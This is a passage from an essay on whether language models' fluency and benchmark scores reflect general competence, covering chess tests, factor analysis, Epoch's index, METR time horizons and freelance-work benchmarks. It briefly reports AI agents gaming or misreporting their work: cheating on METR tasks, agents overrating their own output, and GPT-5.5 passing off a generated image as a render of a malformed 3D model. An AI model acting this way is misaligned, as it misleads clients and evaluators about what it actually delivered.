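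Fluency is part of the skill in Werewolf. A werewolf who argues smoothly will survive longer, so a persuasive model can win without reasoning better than its opponents. The other players need to notice when a plausible story contradicts earlier events, which is closer to functional competence. A win rate combines these two skills unless the organisers report results for each role separately.

### Why not just use an engine?

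One objection to testing a language model's unaided chess is that anyone who wants the best move can get it from Stockfish, which is free and far stronger than any human. An assistant with access to tools can do the same. On this view, the test is as pointless as testing an accountant's long division, and it underestimates what the model can do in practice.

Tang's experiments offer some support. He had a general model with 3 billion parameters try up to ten moves per position, while an engine rejected illegal or unhelpful ones and listed the legal alternatives. The model produced at least one legal move in 95.3% of positions, compared with 50.8% for ten tries without feedback. Its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 21.2%. However, in a position with 35 legal moves, ten different legal moves chosen at random would include a particular move 29% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement therefore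 came from the engine's feedback, so the experiment is little evidence of how well the language model plays chess.

The reply to the accountant comparison is that most work has no equivalent of Stockfish. A lawyer drafting a contract or an engineer planning a repair must, like a chess player, follow strict rules, keep track of a changing situation and anticipate what could go wrong, but no program can supply the right next step. Unaided chess tests whether a model can do these things on its own, and giving it an engine would defeat that purpose.

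This reply holds only if models that do well at chess also tend to do well at other tasks. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between models' chess scores and their scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on chess and report that it also improved at coding, mathematics and logic. The training rewarded written reasoning, so the model may have benefited from practice in reasoning rather than from chess itself.

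Systems built specifically for chess, such as Deep Blue or KinGPT, can also score highly. Good play by a model not specially trained for chess is better evidence of a broader ability to plan, but outsiders usually don't know how much chess was in a commercial model's training data.

A chess engine such as Stockfish can supply a winning move and the likely replies, but it doesn't give reasons in words, so an assistant that calls it still has to work out why the move is good. QUEEN is connected directly to a chess network and plays like a grandmaster, yet it often describes its own moves incorrectly. A student who wants to learn from the answer needs a correct explanation as well as a good move.

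## Whether abilities rise together and carry over to long work

Language models' scores rise together on many pairs of tests besides chess and programming. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the models they had in common, using only pairs that shared enough models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks from the same category. This is the best evidence against a wide gap between fluency and general competence, since a model that had only learned to sound right would be unlikely to improve at competition mathematics, programming and science questions together.

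### How researchers find a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, explained why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have borrowed his method, factor analysis, for language models. They start with a table of models and tests, like this invented one:

| | Mathematics | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 30 |
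| Model B | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| Model C | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| Model D | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The simplest version of the analysis, called principal component analysis, has four steps:

1. Rescale each column so that every test has the same mean and the same spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Here the correlations are 0.96, 0.99 and 0.91.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
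4. Work out what share of all the variation the first component accounts for, then look for further components in what remains.

If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

In the invented table, the correlations average about 0.955, so the first component accounts for about 97% of the variation. Even if the tests were unrelated, it would account for a third with three tests and a tenth with ten, so the share means little unless you know how many tests were used.

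### One factor or several

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and Conway (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Each factor related differently to model size and instruction tuning, and the researchers warned that a change that improves one ability might impair another.

Most later studies found that a single factor dominates. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to sort the tests on a public leaderboard into separate abilities, but no version fitted the data acceptably. A general factor behind every test, plus a smaller one that mixed reading, writing and specialist knowledge, did fit, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024)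 found one component with 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found 75%, using 156 models and ten benchmarks.

The two results are closer than they sound, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors were correlated; the correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests, because the number of factors means little unless the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and the right set for AI may be different.

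The main analysis in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covered 77 pretrained models from 21 families, none of them yet tuned to follow instructions or please raters. The first component was again a weighted average of every test, followed by smaller ones for reasoning and programming. The common factor therefore can't be a product of that later tuning, a possibility the other studies can't rule out. This fits the argument that learning to predict text well enough brings many abilities with it.

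### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models released years apart have seldom taken the same benchmarks, because the old ones saturate. Epoch AI uses the agreement between tests to get round this. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark's scores, which we can write as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

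This method uses the item-response curve again, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. If a 2023 model and a 2026 model were never tested on the same benchmark, but each shares some benchmarks with a 2025 model, the fit can still place all three on one scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

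Epoch AI's ECI combines 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model. That number predicts the model's scores on the individual benchmarks well, with a median correlation of 0.90, though this is partly automatic because each benchmark is an input to the index. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so at least one benchmark measures something the index mostly misses. Epoch AI calls the method an early attempt.

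Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the single number leaves out. In the data behind the index, the first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on the different tests. That is less than in the studies above, probably because the tests are more varied. The analysis filled in many missing scores using results from similar models, which could make the general component look stronger than it is because the filled-in scores follow those models' patterns.

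The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In the one it calls "deep", a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability needs its own work, but customers want all of them and developers have the money to supply them. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

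"Claudiness" is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models turned out strong at coding but unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Artificial Analysis reports similar unevenness in OpenAI's November 2026 releases. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra on the general index but nothing on the coding index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the general index but lost 3 on the coding index, mostly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

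The results from untuned models favour the deep explanation, and so does a test of ordinary work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks, derived from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Progress was mostly continuous and broad, with little sign of the abrupt gains on a few tasks at a time that we might expect if developers were working on each skill separately. But developers who worked on every skill at once would also produce broad progress, and the study covered only tasks that a language model could attempt in text.

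A cleaner test would use an unusual task that no developer had prepared for and check whether scores on it follow the general component. Epoch AI suggests this test but points out that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. For a user, the two worlds differ mainly on tasks nobody has tested. In the deep world, a high general score is a good reason to trust a model with such a task, but in the contingent world it is a good reason only if the developer trained for something similar.

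### What a correlation of 0.8 leaves open

Squaring the correlation between two tests gives the share of variance they have in common, so a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% unexplained. With that correlation, if scores are normally distributed and you pick two models at random, the one that does better on the first test will also do better on the second about 80% of the time.

The correlation between tests is less useful for choosing between the leading models, which is usually what people want to do. Their scores are close together, and a correlation weakens when the range of scores narrows. If the models you are considering have half the usual spread on the first test, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.55, and the model that scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other only 69% of the time.

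Release date has the opposite effect. Models ranging from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 will rank in much the same order on almost any test, because the later models are larger and had more training. Epoch AI makes this point about its own correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tried to remove the effect. All 28 correlations between its eight benchmarks were positive, with a mean of 0.82, and all remained positive after it subtracted the linear trend over time. That trend therefore doesn't fully explain the correlations. But the correction doesn't separate general ability from size, because large and small models come out in the same year. The paper's main component also came from only 19 models.

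The same study reports that tests such as GSM8K and GPQA correlate negatively once the general component is removed. I would be cautious about reading this as a trade-off between abilities, because the remainders have to cancel out across the tests, so some negative correlations will appear regardless.

A correlation across models also can't show that any one model performs evenly across tasks. If every law score in the invented table were 40 points lower, Model D would have 85 in mathematics and 45 in law, and all four models would do poorly in law. Every correlation would stay the same, because correlations depend only on how scores vary around each test's average, and a weakness that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't affect that variation.

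### Where fluency fits

Most of these studies compare tests of competence with one another, so they don't directly measure how fluency relates to other abilities. The closest measure is Burnell and colleagues' core language modelling factor, which correlated with comprehension at 0.43, according to *Quantifying construct validity*. By the same calculation as before, the better of two models at language modelling would also be better at comprehension about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the two rose together loosely in the models of 2023, though loss on text is also partly a measure of knowledge.

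The relation is probably weaker among today's leading models because they differ little in fluency, and a quality that hardly varies can't predict much. Most of the models that Bhaskar and colleagues compared on chess, for example, had almost identical fluency scores.

In an ordinary population of models, the better-liked ones may well be more capable. But when a developer trains a model to be liked, human preference can become a poor measure of the general factor, as the Cohere team's experiment with arena data suggests.

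### Small errors in long tasks

Most benchmark questions require one answer, but a job that runs for hours requires hundreds of actions, so small error rates compound, as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error makes the job fail, it has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing 100 steps.

By the same arithmetic, a small gain in per-step reliability can look like dramatic progress on long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. Raising that rate to 99.9% would add less than a point to its score on a short benchmark, but it would give the agent an even chance of finishing a job ten times as long, at 693 steps.

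Real errors are often neither independent nor fatal. A programmer who makes a typing mistake sees the program fail and corrects it. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Errors can also be worse than the formula assumes. An agent that misreads the client's instructions at step 3 may carry out the next 97 steps perfectly and deliver something useless. An agent's ability to check its own work can therefore matter as much as how often it makes mistakes.

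### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. When an agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person, so the horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the agent spends on them.

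tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Asking for four successes in five instead of one in two made the manageable task more than five times shorter. If we extend the curve through those two points, the horizon is about 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. The last figure is only an extrapolation. METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99% horizon.

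The two figures also provide a test of the simple theory that errors accumulate. If GPT-5 had run a constant risk of a fatal error for each minute a task takes a human, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes, and it would have completed only 6% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon. Its actual 80% horizon was shorter, and METR's curve gives a 24% success rate for the longer tasks, so length was evidently not the only thing that affected whether it succeeded.

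METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model does reliably can therefore do much better than the 50% success rate suggests, and trying again will help only on tasks with mixed results.

Later values are much higher and much less certain:

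- Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.
- When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours.
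- METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating.

The best models could do nearly all of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) acknowledged that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, after correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's new evaluations. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. No model met the standard on open-ended work that requires judgement.

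That exception is the main criticism of the method. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about jobs, and METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work supports him. Programs score every task, no task involves other agents, and few have a penalty for mistakes. METR adds that its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and that scores drop substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It also expects horizons to differ enormously between fields. A one-week horizon refers to well-specified programming tasks that would take someone new to the project a week.

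### Paid work

In two benchmarks from late 2025, professionals judge the kind of work clients pay for. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Experienced people from each task's occupation compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model won or tied just under half of the comparisons.

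A month later Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Both tests count a tie with the professional as a success, so the difference must come mostly from the work itself. GDPval tasks require fairly compact documents, while the Remote Labor Index consists of whole freelance projects, including 3D models, architectural plans, videos, music and data analysis. The organisers collected 550 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork and kept 240, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

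At launch, 45.6% of the failed projects were amateurish and 35.7% were incomplete, for example because a video stopped early. In others, a house changed shape from one view to the next. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and finding data.

The scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models. The last column shows how many projects an AI judge would have accepted.

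| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | – |

An increase from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year is far too large to be luck, although the 2-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 amounts to only five projects. Some of the increase came from the setup rather than the models. The launch agents had a budget of $30 per project, while the newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours in a desktop environment with more than 30 professional programs. Because the working agents tended to overrate their own output, a second agent also inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. This kind of error recovery makes success on long tasks more likely, but here people had to build it into the software around the model.

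The AI judge had matched the human verdicts on earlier models, but it accepted more than twice as many of the newer models' projects as people did. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of that model. The picture GPT-5.5 delivered looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was a malformed block without textures. A judge would notice this only by opening the file. Such work is like a fluent wrong answer in visual form, and it is getting more convincing. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can track progress even though it overstates how well the models perform.

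On these projects, an agent's success rate didn't fall as the time a human needed increased and, if anything, rose slightly. An agent can finish hours' worth of programming in minutes but may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly. A time horizon therefore can't summarise this work. Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's programming tasks was already too long for METR to measure reliably. Fable 5 came out later and still failed about five out of six freelance projects with a median length of 11.5 hours.

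These benchmarks don't test every part of a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But every task comes with a clear description and the necessary files, whereas most professions also involve finding out what the client wants. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with a client.

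### Research, and work inside AI companies

Research is a harder case because part of the job is deciding what is worth doing. In July 2026, for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

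Two cases can't establish a success rate. An agent that produced acceptable research half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four, and researchers may be strict with a rival version of their own project. The study is useful because the agents could do the engineering, which has pass-or-fail tests and is where training on checkable answers helps most, but fell short in the part that only an expert reader can assess.

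Data from inside AI companies also suggest that ordinary work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks. Naam, a commentator sceptical of rapid forecasts, compares data Google and OpenAI have published on their staff's use of AI. Agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates from the ECI and METR's trend would be 41 and 33 times as long.

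Some of this difference comes from definitions. METR times a skilled person who is new to the project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three or four times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This slower growth is harder to interpret, because people give more difficult work to a better assistant. If OpenAI's researchers began to hand over trickier 16-minute tasks, the success rate could stay flat while the models improved.

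Evidence from Anthropic supports the other side. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times and applied to the kinds of task that are easy to measure. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If that is right, the models are already doing valuable work in a difficult field, even though there are things they can't yet do alone. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report.

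### Forecasts of benchmarks and forecasts of work

Forecasters have tended to expect too little of AI on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts, concluded in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Even bold predictions have sometimes been nearly right. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included a curve that reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of that year. When GPT-5 was released in August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how a model with eight times that horizon would arrive by December. No such model arrived by then, but by Naam's figure Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours early in 2026, a few months late.

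The same scenario looks much less accurate as a forecast of work. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100, although its authors had warned that real times might differ greatly from benchmark times and have since revised their forecasts. So models often passed tests that skeptics doubted they would pass, but people were often wrong to expect that those models could therefore do the job.

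How much this matters depends on whether the gap stays the same size. If task lengths for real work doubled every 3.6 months, as in METR's trend, a constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. If the gap is widening, as Naam believes based on a few months of data from one company, the delay is longer, but nobody can yet say by how much. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the finished work, rose sixfold in under a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress on benchmarks doesn't carry over to real work.
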